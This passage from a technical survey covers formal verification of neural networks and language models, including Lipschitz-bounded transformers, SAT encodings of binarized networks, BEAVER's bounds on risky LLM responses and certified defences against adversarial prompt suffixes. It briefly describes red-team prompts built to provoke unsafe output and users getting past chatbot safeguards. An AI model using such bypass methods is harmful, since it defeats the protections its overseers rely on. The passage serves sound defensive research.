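*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that a real model's tokens are bounded, so a finite Lipschitz constant exists. But it can be very large. If each of twelve layers has a constant of 67, the product is about $10^{22}$. Layer normalization can also make the constant large, because it divides by a standard deviation that can be close to zero.

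Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, changed the architecture so that they could compute and limit the constant. They removed layer normalization, divided GELU by its steepest slope and reduced the attention scores. A normal transformer adds each block's output to its input, which can double the constant even if the block's own constant is 1. With $N$ layers, they used the weighted average

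$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac1N\,\mathrm{block}(x)$$

instead. After every training step they also limited the norm of each weight matrix. The table shows their results for language models with 145 million parameters, trained on web text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly.

| Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary transformer) | none | 39.4% | 3.280 |
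| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 5.047 |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 3.567 |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 3.280 |

On a geometric average, the model with a bound of 10 assigns the correct token about one-sixth of the probability that the ordinary model assigns. The last model matches the ordinary one but was trained on four times as much text.

A Lipschitz bound of $10^{264}$ is too large to certify anything useful. The certified radius is roughly the margin divided by this bound, so even a margin of 10 gives a radius of about $10^{-263}$. Double-precision arithmetic cannot represent a change to the number 1 smaller than about $10^{-16}$, and replacing a word changes the input far more than that.

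The true constant is probably much smaller than the bound. The weighted average keeps the constant at 1 only if activations stay small, and larger weights allow activations to grow from layer to layer. The attention bound then grows with the largest activations the weights could produce, and these increases multiply. But on a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation in the last model exceeded 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. A method that computed bounds for particular inputs might therefore certify more than the global constant does.

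Even a Lipschitz bound of 10 may certify little, because Newhouse and colleagues measure changes by their root mean square, which averages over all entries. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single token's score can change by about 224 times the root mean square if the other scores stay fixed.

The smaller model, with 2 million parameters and three layers, did better. Trained on Shakespeare, it had a Lipschitz bound below 2 and a loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a standard baseline that may not have been well tuned. The difficulty therefore seems to grow with the model's depth and the demands of the task.

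Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, show that a small Lipschitz constant need not limit what attention can express. They write attention as a gradient step on a convex function, like the ReLU layer above, and keep the step short enough that the layer has constant 1 with respect to the query token. Transformers built this way can approximate any suitably bounded function of a query and its context. The constant for changes to the context is finite but can exceed 1. The theorem also does not provide a way to train such models. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

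### Binarized networks as logic

In a binarized network, the weights and the hidden neurons' outputs are 1 or −1. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, gave the first exact translation of such a network into a Boolean formula. One of their examples is a neuron that computes $x_1 - x_2 - 0.5$, rescales the result by batch normalization and outputs its sign. With the normalization constants they chose, the output is 1 exactly when

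$$x_1 - x_2 \ge -1.27.$$

The left side is always a whole number, so rounding the threshold up to −1 changes nothing. The inequality fails only when $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = 1$. If we read 1 as true and −1 as false, the neuron computes "$x_1$ or not $x_2$".

A neuron with more inputs checks whether at least $C$ of its inputs, some of them negated, are true. The formula counts them with extra variables. Let $r_{i,j}$ mean that at least $j$ of the first $i$ inputs $l_1, \dots, l_i$ are true. Then

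$$r_{i,j} \;\Leftrightarrow\; \bigl(l_i \wedge r_{i-1,j-1}\bigr) \vee r_{i-1,j}.$$

The formulas for all the neurons, combined with the negated specification, form a single satisfiability (SAT) problem. Any solution is a counterexample, and a proof that no solution exists is a certificate. The encoding introduces no relaxation or rounding error, but the problem is still NP-complete because individual neurons can represent the clauses of a 3-SAT formula.

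Narodytska and colleagues tested 200 images for each setting. On plain handwritten digits, a SAT solver settled 180 cases when every pixel could change by one gray level and 191 when the limit was five. With photographs behind the digits, the number fell from 191 to 104. Cheng, Nührenberg, Huang and Ruess independently developed a similar translation in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017) and found that the solver could get stuck on some properties.

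### Faster proofs at a cost in accuracy

Binarized networks were at first harder to verify than ReLU networks. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) made them easier to verify than ReLU networks by changing both the solver and the training. Their solver directly handles constraints of the form "at least $C$ of these are true" and keeps a running count for each neuron, which made it more than 100 times faster than an unmodified solver.

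They also trained the networks to have few nonzero weights in every layer, since a single dense layer can make the problem slow to solve. On one small digit classifier, this reduced the average solving time from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds. A further penalty keeps the counting thresholds low, so a few known inputs often determine a neuron's output. On a larger digit classifier, this penalty reduced the average solving time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005 seconds but lowered ordinary accuracy from 98.9% to 96.3%.

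Jia and Rinard compared their results with those of the ReLU networks that Xiao and colleagues had trained for stability. The next table shows results for the larger of two architectures, with the change to each pixel limited separately. Times are averages per image and include setting up the problem.

| Task and radius | Binarized: ordinary / certified | Time | ReLU: ordinary / certified | Time |
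|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 97.5% / 91.7% | 0.11 s | 99.0% / 95.6% | 157 s |
| Digits, 0.3 | 96.4% / 77.6% | 0.12 s | 97.5% / 59.6% | 204 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 47.4% / 30.5% | 0.18 s | 61.4% / 41.4% | 366 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.0% / 22.6% | 0.18 s | 42.8% / 19.8% | 422 s |

Across both architectures, the binarized networks were 338 to 2,441 times faster to verify than the ReLU networks. Most of the ReLU time went into computing neuron bounds, which newer verifiers do much faster on graphics processors, so the advantage would be smaller today. The binarized network's lead in certified accuracy at radius 0.3 comes largely from the large ReLU network timing out on 24% of the images. The smaller ReLU network reached 80.7% certified accuracy.

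On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the binarized network certifies less than half as many images as Kaulen's best ReLU network does.

Because the solver settled every case, its results also show how much attacks can overestimate robustness. On the smaller binarized digit network at radius 0.3, 80.7% of images withstood a standard attack, but only 66.4% were robust. The sign function has zero slope almost everywhere, so attacks that follow the gradient have to use an approximation and miss many counterexamples.

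*Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) describes a solver that writes out a proof whenever it finds no counterexample. A separate, formally verified program checks the proof, so a bug in the solver cannot produce a false certificate unnoticed. The method also handles counting questions, such as how many allowed inputs violate a property, which verifiers for other kinds of networks rarely answer.

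## What has been certified about large language models

Researchers can prove properties of a trained language model in two ways. They can follow a whole set of inputs through its layers, which requires bounding the output of every nonlinearity. Or they can run the model many times and reason about its outputs, in which case the nonlinearities don't matter. The first approach is already difficult for GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. The second has produced a different kind of guarantee for a model with 70 billion parameters.

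### Passing a set of inputs through the whole model

Newer projects apply zonotopes, which DeepT used for small transformers, to language models. In vector form, a zonotope is the set

$$\{\,c + \beta_1 g_1 + \dots + \beta_p g_p \;:\; -1 \le \beta_i \le 1\,\}.$$

The vector $c$ is its center, and the vectors $g_i$, called generators, give the effect of each unknown $\beta_i$. Linear layers need no approximation, because the verifier can apply the weights to the center and to every generator. For an activation, the verifier picks a straight line close to the curve and adds a new unknown to cover the error.

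Suppose a ReLU has the input $z = \beta_1$. Its output always lies between $z/2$ and $z/2 + \tfrac12$, so the verifier writes it as

$$y = 0.25 + 0.5\beta_1 + 0.25\beta_2.$$

If a later layer computes $y - z/2$, the $\beta_1$ terms cancel, leaving the exact range of 0 to 0.5. Interval arithmetic would give −0.5 to 1.5.

Two groups with tools in the 2026 competition work on verifying large language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies zonotopes to language models with CORA, the verifier that came sixth. Ladner and colleagues list *ZonoGPT* (2026), by Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, among the work behind NeuralSAT. It is a step towards an abstract domain for large GPT models, which is a way of representing sets of values, with rules for passing them through each operation.

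Size is a problem because every approximated activation adds an unknown. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks, each with 3,072 GELU activations per token. For a text of 20 tokens, the GELUs alone add about 737,000 unknowns. By the last block, each of the 15,360 entries in the token vectors could need a coefficient for every unknown, and storing those coefficients in single precision would take about 45 gigabytes. A text twice as long would need four times as much memory.

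Verifiers therefore occasionally replace the zonotope with a simpler one that contains it. *RAZeR* (2026) describes two common ways to do this, enclosing some generators in a box or absorbing them into the remaining ones. Either way, the set usually grows. If two values both equal $0.1\beta$, their difference is zero, but boxing gives each value its own unknown, so the difference can then be anything from −0.2 to 0.2. *RAZeR* balances boxing and absorption at each step, accounting for how the set will change in later steps.

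More memory would also help. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that standard bound-propagation programs keep all weights and line coefficients on a single graphics processor. They used two techniques from the training of large models to adapt the software behind α,β-CROWN so that it divides these matrices among several processors. This lets larger networks fit in memory but does not tighten the bounds.

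Zhang and colleagues extended their method from attention heads to the output of a complete GPT-2 small. They tried to certify that the most likely next token stays the same when every entry of the input vectors can change by up to 0.002, which requires that token's score to stay above those of the 50,256 other tokens. They succeeded for only 20 of 50 texts.

However, the method relies on a sampled estimate of its approximation error, doubled in these results as a safety margin. Multiplying the estimate by 1.5 instead raised the certified share to 54% but produced some false certificates in tests. Ataei's certificates for GPT-2 don't depend on such a factor, but they cover only single attention heads, and the compact proofs cover only one-layer models.

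The certified sets are also tiny. Changing each of the 768 entries in a token's vector by up to 0.002 moves the vector by at most 0.055, which is rarely enough to turn one word into another.

The yearly competition provides little evidence about models of this size. The only text benchmark in its regular track uses a sentence classifier with about 4,000 parameters, and GPT-2 small has about 31,000 times as many.

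### Bounding the responses to one prompt

A language model doesn't give one answer to a prompt. It gives a probability for every possible next token, and a program draws one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response $s = t_1 t_2 \cdots t_n$ to a prompt $p$ is therefore a product:

$$\mu(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid p,\, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes sound bounds on the probability that a model's response satisfies a property. The property can be anything that a deterministic program can check by reading the response, such as whether it contains a private email address.

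The possible responses form a tree that branches at every token. BEAVER always takes the most probable branch it has not yet resolved. If the response there is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probabilities of all the next tokens. If it is complete, BEAVER checks whether the response has the property. The lower bound is the total probability of the responses that passed the check, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that failed.

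Suppose the property is that the response contains no digits, and the first token is "Sorry" with probability 0.6, "555" with probability 0.3, or "Maybe" with probability 0.1. The response then ends with probability 0.9 after "Sorry" and 0.8 after "555".

| Step | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on the prompt | 0 | 1 |
| Run it on "Sorry" (0.6) | 0 | 1 |
| Check the response "Sorry" (0.54): no digits | 0.54 | 1 |
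| Run it on "555" (0.3) | 0.54 | 1 |
| Check the response "555" (0.24): digits | 0.54 | 0.76 |

The gap of 0.22 is the probability of everything still unresolved: 0.1 for "Maybe" and 0.06 each for longer responses that begin with "Sorry" or "555". If the developer requires a probability of at least 0.9, the prompt has already failed after three runs of the model.

Some violations are permanent. No later token can remove the digits from "555", so BEAVER can immediately count the whole 0.3 probability as a violation. In this example, that lowers the upper bound to 0.7 after a single run.

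BEAVER stops when no unresolved branch has a probability above a tolerance $\epsilon$ (here a probability, not a perturbation radius). Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier of this type can meet this condition in fewer runs. A branch is never more probable than the branch it grew from, so any such verifier has to expand every unresolved branch above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those.

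### Five models, and a comparison with sampling

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. In the first, the model should not reveal any of 3,294 email addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron. In the second, it completes C or C++ code, and a rule-based detector looks for insecure lines. In the third, it continues a provocative text, and a classifier scores the continuation for toxicity. Each task had 300 prompts, which paired ordinary requests with system prompts designed to provoke bad behavior. Responses were limited to 16 tokens in the first task and 32 in the others.

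They called a prompt "risky" if the bounds proved that the model violates the property more than 10% of the time, "safe" if the bounds proved that it does so at most 10% of the time, and "open" otherwise.

| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
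| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Size made little difference to whether the method worked. The program ran on one graphics processor (two for Llama). It took about two minutes for a single prompt and less than 25 minutes for 300 prompts when it handled 32 at a time.

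The BEAVER paper compares its verifier with one that draws complete responses at random and adds up the exact probability of each distinct response. With the same budget, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky for toxicity, but only 1.2 times as many for insecure code. On the short email responses, the two reached similar verdicts, though sampling needed 13 times as many runs.

The factor of 7.6 is weaker evidence about sampling in general than it seems, because much of BEAVER's lead probably comes from its ability to count all the continuations of a toxic opening together. A toxic text can continue in countless ways, each with a minute probability, so a verifier that adds up complete responses one by one makes almost no progress.

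Ordinary statistical sampling would also settle many of these prompts. If a model violates the property at most 10% of the time, the chance of ten violations in ten samples is at most one in ten billion. Ten samples of 32 tokens take 320 runs, fewer than the 511 that BEAVER averaged for Llama on toxicity. Unlike such a test, BEAVER has no chance of sampling error, but its "safe" verdict still allows violations in up to 10% of responses.

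Long responses are the main obstacle. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.99 at every step, the most likely response has a probability of 0.72 after 32 tokens but only about 0.00004 ($0.99^{1000}$) after 1,000. That is far below the tolerance of 0.001 used for code and toxicity, so BEAVER would stop without having checked any complete response. It could not prove a prompt safe, though it could still prove one risky if violations appeared early.

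Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the chains and bounded only the answers. For two such models, when the chain contained a secure draft of the code, the final answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. Checking only the reasoning would have missed this risk.

### What a guarantee for one prompt leaves out

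The activation function doesn't matter to BEAVER, which works from the next-token probabilities and would work the same way if they came from ReLU, SwiGLU or bilinear layers. This is because BEAVER doesn't have to establish what the network does on a set of inputs. Each run evaluates the network at a single point, which is easy for any architecture, and the difficulty comes from the number of possible responses.

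However, the guarantee covers only one prompt, not similar ones. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about two million variants that differ in one token. Checking them all at a rate of 300 prompts every 25 minutes would take almost four months, and allowing a second token to change would multiply the number of prompts by almost a million.

Wadhwa and colleagues extend the method to many prompts by sampling. They drew each task's 300 prompts at random from a much larger collection, so the share of risky prompts in the sample gives a confidence interval for the share in the whole collection. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the email prompts are risky for each model. For toxicity, the lower bound is at least 83% for Gemma, Qwen2.5 and Llama, but only 14% and 26% for the two Qwen3 models. An attacker needs only one risky prompt, whereas these bounds describe how common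 such prompts are.

The bounds also hold only for the model's unmodified probabilities (a "temperature" of 1) and only for someone who can see those probabilities. That is usually the developer or a user of an open-weight model.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also only runs the network, but it certifies a region of inputs. It builds a new classifier that adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer.

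In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved how robust the new classifier is. Let the noise be normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, and suppose that a noisy copy gets the answer $A$ with probability $p > \tfrac12$. Then the smoothed classifier answers $A$ for every input within the Euclidean distance

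$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. For $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 0.32.

The proof considers all classifiers with the same $p$ and finds one for which shifting the input lowers $p$ the most. Its boundary is a plane perpendicular to the shift. If the plane lies at distance $\sigma t$ from the input, then $p = \Phi(t)$, and moving the input by $r$ toward the plane lowers this to $\Phi(t - r/\sigma)$. The majority is therefore lost only when $r$ reaches $\sigma t$. The argument doesn't depend on what is inside the network, which doesn't even have to be continuous.

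Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a real network, so the certifier estimates it from votes, with a small chance of error. The next table shows the best case, in which all the votes agree, for $\sigma = 0.25$ and a confidence level of 99.9%.

| Votes | $p$ is at least | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.375 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.616 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 0.953 |

A thousand times as many runs increase the radius only about two and a half times. More noise would also increase it, but would make the images harder to classify.

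Even so, smoothing did well on large images early on. With 100,000 votes per image, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1. Seven years later, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies 22.4% at a radius of 1. But LipNeXt needs only one run per image, and its certificate has no chance of error from sampling.

Text requires a different kind of noise, because there is no such thing as a word plus a small number. One option is to hide most of the words at random. Take a text of 40 words and show the classifier only four of them at a time. If an attacker replaces three words, the chance that a random selection avoids all three is

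$$\frac{36 \cdot 35 \cdot 34}{40 \cdot 39 \cdot 38} \approx 0.723.$$

For those selections the classifier's input is unchanged, so its vote cannot change. The attacker can influence at most 27.7% of the votes, so an answer with more than 77.7% keeps its majority whichever three words are replaced. Zeng and colleagues used a refined version of this argument in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (2021). They certified more than half of the news items in one collection against any change of five words, and more than half of a set of film-review sentences against any change of two.

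These certificates cover replacements by real words, whereas the small balls around GPT-2's word vectors hardly ever contain another real word. However, the classifier has to work from fragments of the text. Four words out of 40 may be enough to recognize a sports report, but not to follow an instruction, where hiding the word "not" can reverse the meaning. Voting also requires a short list of possible answers, because two free-form responses are almost never identical.

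For chat models, such a certificate therefore fits most naturally on a filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Kumar and colleagues protect such a filter by erasing tokens systematically instead of at random. To guard against an added ending of up to 20 tokens, they run the filter on the full prompt and on the 20 versions made by removing between 1 and 20 tokens from the end. If an attacker has added such an ending to a harmful request, one of these 21 versions is the original request. So if the filter recognizes the original request as harmful, no ending of up to 20 tokens can hide it. With Llama 2 as the filter, this guarantee held for more than 90% of the harmful prompts they tested. It doesn't cover requests that the attacker has reworded.

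Smoothing also suits mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. A tiny change in the input can switch a token to another sub-network and make the output jump, so these models have no finite Lipschitz constant. Smoothing can handle such jumps, and *CertMoE* (2026) develops a form of it that accounts for this routing.

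## Whether a frontier model could be built to be verifiable

Existing certificates for language models cover either tiny regions around one text or the possible responses to one prompt. Some researchers want a guarantee about what an AI system does to the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes what this would take. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it fails.

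They argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory has since helped cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and argue that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling an AI more intelligent than people, because no system can do what is provably impossible. They add that computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This is correct in principle for a digital system, but the only proof may be a check of every case, such as all $3^{784}$ variants of a handwritten digit, which nobody could carry out.

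### The network, its design or its output

Researchers could approach verification in three ways. They can prove properties of a finished network, as most verification tools do. They can design a network so that proofs are easier, for instance by bounding its Lipschitz constant. Or they can have an ordinary model write programs and plans, together with proofs, and run only those whose proofs pass a check. The choice of nonlinearity matters only for the first two approaches, because in the third the proof is about the program or plan, not the network that wrote it.

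Tegmark and Omohundro favor replacing the network with ordinary code. They expect that powerful verified systems "will generally not be neural networks", whose inner workings seem too messy for proofs. In their view, networks are so useful because gradients make them easy to train, and once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary code could run it just as well. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that learned to add numbers. An automated program turned it into Python code, and a proof in the verification language Dafny showed that the code adds all numbers correctly. Nobody has extracted a language model's abilities as code in this way, and there may be no compact program to extract.

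Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how developers build the AI. A verifier can check each output before it takes effect, even if the network behind it remains a black box. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began funding work on this idea in 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally aimed to show that such "gatekeepers" work and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through them.

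The plan has since changed twice. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency stopped looking for a team to develop specialized AI for the task because general models were acquiring the necessary skills. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now builds tools that let AI agents produce verified software, hardware designs and control systems, starting with cybersecurity. One proposed demonstration is a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

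### What AI-written proofs make easier

Until recently, verifying ordinary software took a lot of work. According to Donaldson (2026), the verified operating system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code and about 165,000 lines of proof, or about 19 lines of proof per line of code. When its developers added one feature, verifying the kernel again took about a person-year.

Language models can now write such proofs. A conventional proof checker that uses no AI then confirms every step, so users don't have to trust the model. Donaldson dates the decisive improvement to late 2025, and used AI to complete a sizeable proof in Lean with no earlier experience of it. Donaldson's new project, Keystone, aims to build verified software for serving language models. Its proofs would cover the software that runs the model, but not the content of the model's answers.

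AI can also write verifiers. Vibecheck, which was written by AI, placed second in the 2026 competition. The shortage of skilled labor that long held formal methods back is easing as a result. An AI might also find a much better relaxation for a particular network, but it can't remove the worst-case hardness, because some true properties of ReLU networks have no short proof unless NP equals coNP.

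Even with a faster prover, people also still have to decide what to prove. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and the programme funds tools that help people audit them. AI can help draft a specification or look for cases where two drafts disagree, but a proof checker can't check whether the specification expresses what people want.

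### Nobody can specify harm

Suppose a developer wants to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that this is hard to formalize because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and on many facts about the world, and because people disagree about borderline cases. The developer could instead require that the model never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from the network. A measurable substitute for harm might work in normal situations but fail once a capable system optimizes for it.

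Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the most serious threats are too complex to model. A proof that a chatbot never misinforms would have to cover what readers do with its answers, because even an authentic photograph can mislead when shown out of context. Predicting whether a new virus is dangerous might require simulating a human body for years, whereas the leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing the biology required to a thousand years of progress.

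A commenter on Dickson's essay replies that this argument attacks a stronger proposal than the one actually made. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, for example, a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Checking an order against a fixed list of sequences doesn't require simulating bodies. The reply is fair, but this guarantee is narrower, because the list can't include a pathogen that nobody has thought of.

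Dalrymple and colleagues also answer that a world model can account for its own errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a property proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least

$$(1 - \epsilon)^n.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 1,000 steps, this is only 37%. To reach 99%, $\epsilon$ would have to be about 0.00001. Someone must also justify the value of $\epsilon$ by observation, so the guarantee is only as strong as that estimate. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Stating these assumptions is useful, but they could still be wrong.

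Dickson compares this with the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain failures in the onboard software, but the proof did not cover risks outside the software, which by one analysis make up about 80% of the risk in Mars missions.

Changing the nonlinearity would not produce a definition of harm, but it might help with the narrower requirement about a model's beliefs if it made internal computations easier to read. Bilinear layers show some promise for this. However, analyzing them in language models still depends on features that another network has learned from text, and nobody has proved that such a feature represents a belief.

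### Bounds that loosen with depth and width

Even with a precise specification, a verifier has to compute bounds through every layer of the network. Suppose each layer makes the computed range 10% wider than it should be, and these errors multiply. After 10 layers, the range is 2.6 times as wide as it should be. After 80 layers, the depth of Llama 3.3 70B, it is about 2,000 times as wide.

The outlook is better for very small perturbations, because a curve looks almost straight over a short range. For smooth activations and products, the error of a linear enclosure shrinks with the square of the range's width. As a simple model, suppose the true width stays constant from layer to layer, while each enclosure adds the square of the computed width:

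$$w_{k+1} = w_k + w_k^2.$$

The table shows how many times too wide the computed range becomes.

| Layers | Initial width 0.01 | Initial width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 6.1 |
| 15 | 1.17 | about 16,000 |

With an initial width of 0.01, the range is still less than five times too wide after 80 layers, but with a width of 0.1, the bound is useless after 15. This kind of growth could explain why a method certifies tiny changes to a model's input vectors but fails abruptly at slightly larger ones.

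The nonlinearity affects how much error each layer adds. The slopes of ReLU and tanh never exceed 1, so on wide ranges their errors grow only in proportion to the width, as in the 10% example. The error for a product grows with the square of the width, which makes polynomial and bilinear layers especially sensitive once the bounds are loose. ReLU has an advantage on narrow ranges because most neurons are stable and add no error. Errors still accumulate with all of these nonlinearities.

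Width makes the problem worse, because worst-case bounds don't account for independent errors partly canceling. For a neuron that adds up errors from 8,192 others, the bound can be about 90 times too large.

The simple model also assumes that the network itself does not magnify differences, which a Lipschitz-bounded design can ensure.

### Proofs about a different function

Szász and colleagues stress that running the verifier at higher precision doesn't remove the difference between the real-valued network and the deployed one, because the verifier still wouldn't be analyzing the function that the deployed network computes. On parallel hardware, the order of operations can vary from run to run, which can change the rounding.

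Interval arithmetic can miss the deployed program's result even when it rounds outward. Suppose the verifier evaluates $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ from left to right in single precision. Every step is exact, so it returns the range $[1, 1]$. If the deployed program adds the 1 before subtracting, it gets 0. The verifier's range contains the real-number result but not the program's output. To be sound for the deployment, the verifier must cover every order the hardware might use, which Szász and colleagues argue takes much more computation.

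Language models often run at even lower precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, $256 + 1$ rounds to 256, and storing a number between 1 and 2 can change it by almost 0.004. That is nearly twice the largest change to an input entry allowed in the attempts to certify GPT-2's next token. A proof for the deployed model would have to account for this rounding at every layer.

A network designed for verification might benefit more from a change in its number format than from a change in its activation function. A different activation would not make floating-point addition independent of order. Squaring can even increase rounding errors, because it roughly doubles a relative error, so ten squarings in a row multiply it by about 1,000. Binarized networks add only whole numbers, which gives the same result in any order as long as the format can represent the sums exactly. Szász and colleagues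 also suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which spaces the representable numbers evenly and keeps rounding errors within a known bound.

Dickson raises the related problem that a user who receives a proof about a chatbot can't tell whether the company has connected them to that chatbot. Ammann lists this as an open problem and mentions cryptographic proofs and secure hardware as possible solutions. Either could work with any nonlinearity.

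### Matching the quality of current models

Developers are unlikely to adopt a verifiable architecture that performs much worse than an ordinary one. Bilinear transformers perform nearly as well as ordinary ones at half a billion parameters, but nobody has certified a deep one. Lipschitz-bounded transformers have so far had meaningful certificates only when they were very small or much worse at predicting text. No published architecture combines competitive language modeling with useful guarantees for the whole network.

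Hatfield-Dodds doubts that verified tools could compete with generally capable AI, though he welcomes AI-written verified software as an addition. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that much of the work needs to be done only once, because good specifications and methods make each later system easier to verify. This seems most plausible for firewalls and controllers, whose specifications remain useful for years. It is less convincing for a language model, because every round of training changes the weights and may invalidate the old bounds.

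### Verifying the parts separately

Compositional verification divides a proof into smaller ones. For a network with many blocks, the verifier picks a set $S_k$ for the values entering each block $k$ and proves that every input in $S_k$ produces an output in $S_{k+1}$. The proof is complete if the first set contains all the allowed inputs and every value in the last set satisfies the specification. Different computers can check the blocks at the same time. If developers change block $k$, they only have to redo the proof for that block, as long as the new block still maps $S_k$ into $S_{k+1}$.

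The difficulty is choosing the sets. Suppose the first block turns a number $x$ between 0 and 1 into the pair $(x, 1 - x)$, and the second adds the two values. If the set between the blocks only requires each value to lie between 0 and 1, the proof shows that the output is between 0 and 2. If it also requires the values to sum to 1, the proof shows that the output is exactly 1. In a transformer, each set would have to describe relationships among thousands of values at every token.

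Proofs about ordinary software are also hard to divide into parts. Donaldson quotes the seL4 developers as finding that the interfaces between parts of a proof "are rarely small or stable". Engineers know what most software components should do, but the middle layers of a network have no specification. Dalrymple and colleagues describe research that tries to infer automatically where to divide a network and what conditions should hold between the parts.

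Polynomial layers might allow more precise conditions, because a polynomial condition on a block's output becomes a polynomial condition on its input. But each block multiplies the degree, so the conditions become unmanageable after a few blocks unless the verifier relaxes them again.

Dividing a proof by time works better for some controllers. Suppose a controller halves the distance $x$ from its target at every step. The function $V(x) = x^2$, called a Lyapunov function, then falls to a quarter of its value at each step, so checking a single step proves that the system will always keep approaching the target. Ammann wants AI to search for Lyapunov functions in systems too complex for people to analyze, since checking a candidate can be much easier than finding it. Doing the same for a chatbot would require a function that measures how close a conversation is to causing harm, which raises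 the specification problem again.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can output a proof for a much simpler program to check, which guards against bugs in the verifier. One solver for binarized networks does this. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a general proof checker that is only 300 lines of Python.

For a ReLU network, the proof can consist of the tree of case splits, with a set of multipliers for each final case. The checker confirms that the cases cover all inputs, then uses the multipliers to combine each case's linear constraints into an inequality that rules out a counterexample. This requires only exact arithmetic with fractions. The main drawback is the proof's size, because a search with a million branches produces a proof with up to a million cases.

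The nonlinearity affects how simple the proof checker can be. For polynomials, a sum of squares can serve as the proof. To show that $x^2 - 2x + 2$ is always positive, the verifier can output $(x - 1)^2 + 1$, and the checker only has to multiply it out. Sigmoid and softmax also require proven bounds on the exponential function. Checking the proof protects against bugs in the verifier, but the proof may still use the wrong specification or leave out the deployed model's rounding.

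### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to replace worst-case proofs with estimates derived from a network's structure. In making these estimates, ARC would treat quantities as independent unless there is a reason not to. ARC's *Competing with sampling* calls the goal a "matching sampling principle". Roughly, every network should have a short explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random testing can in the same computing time.

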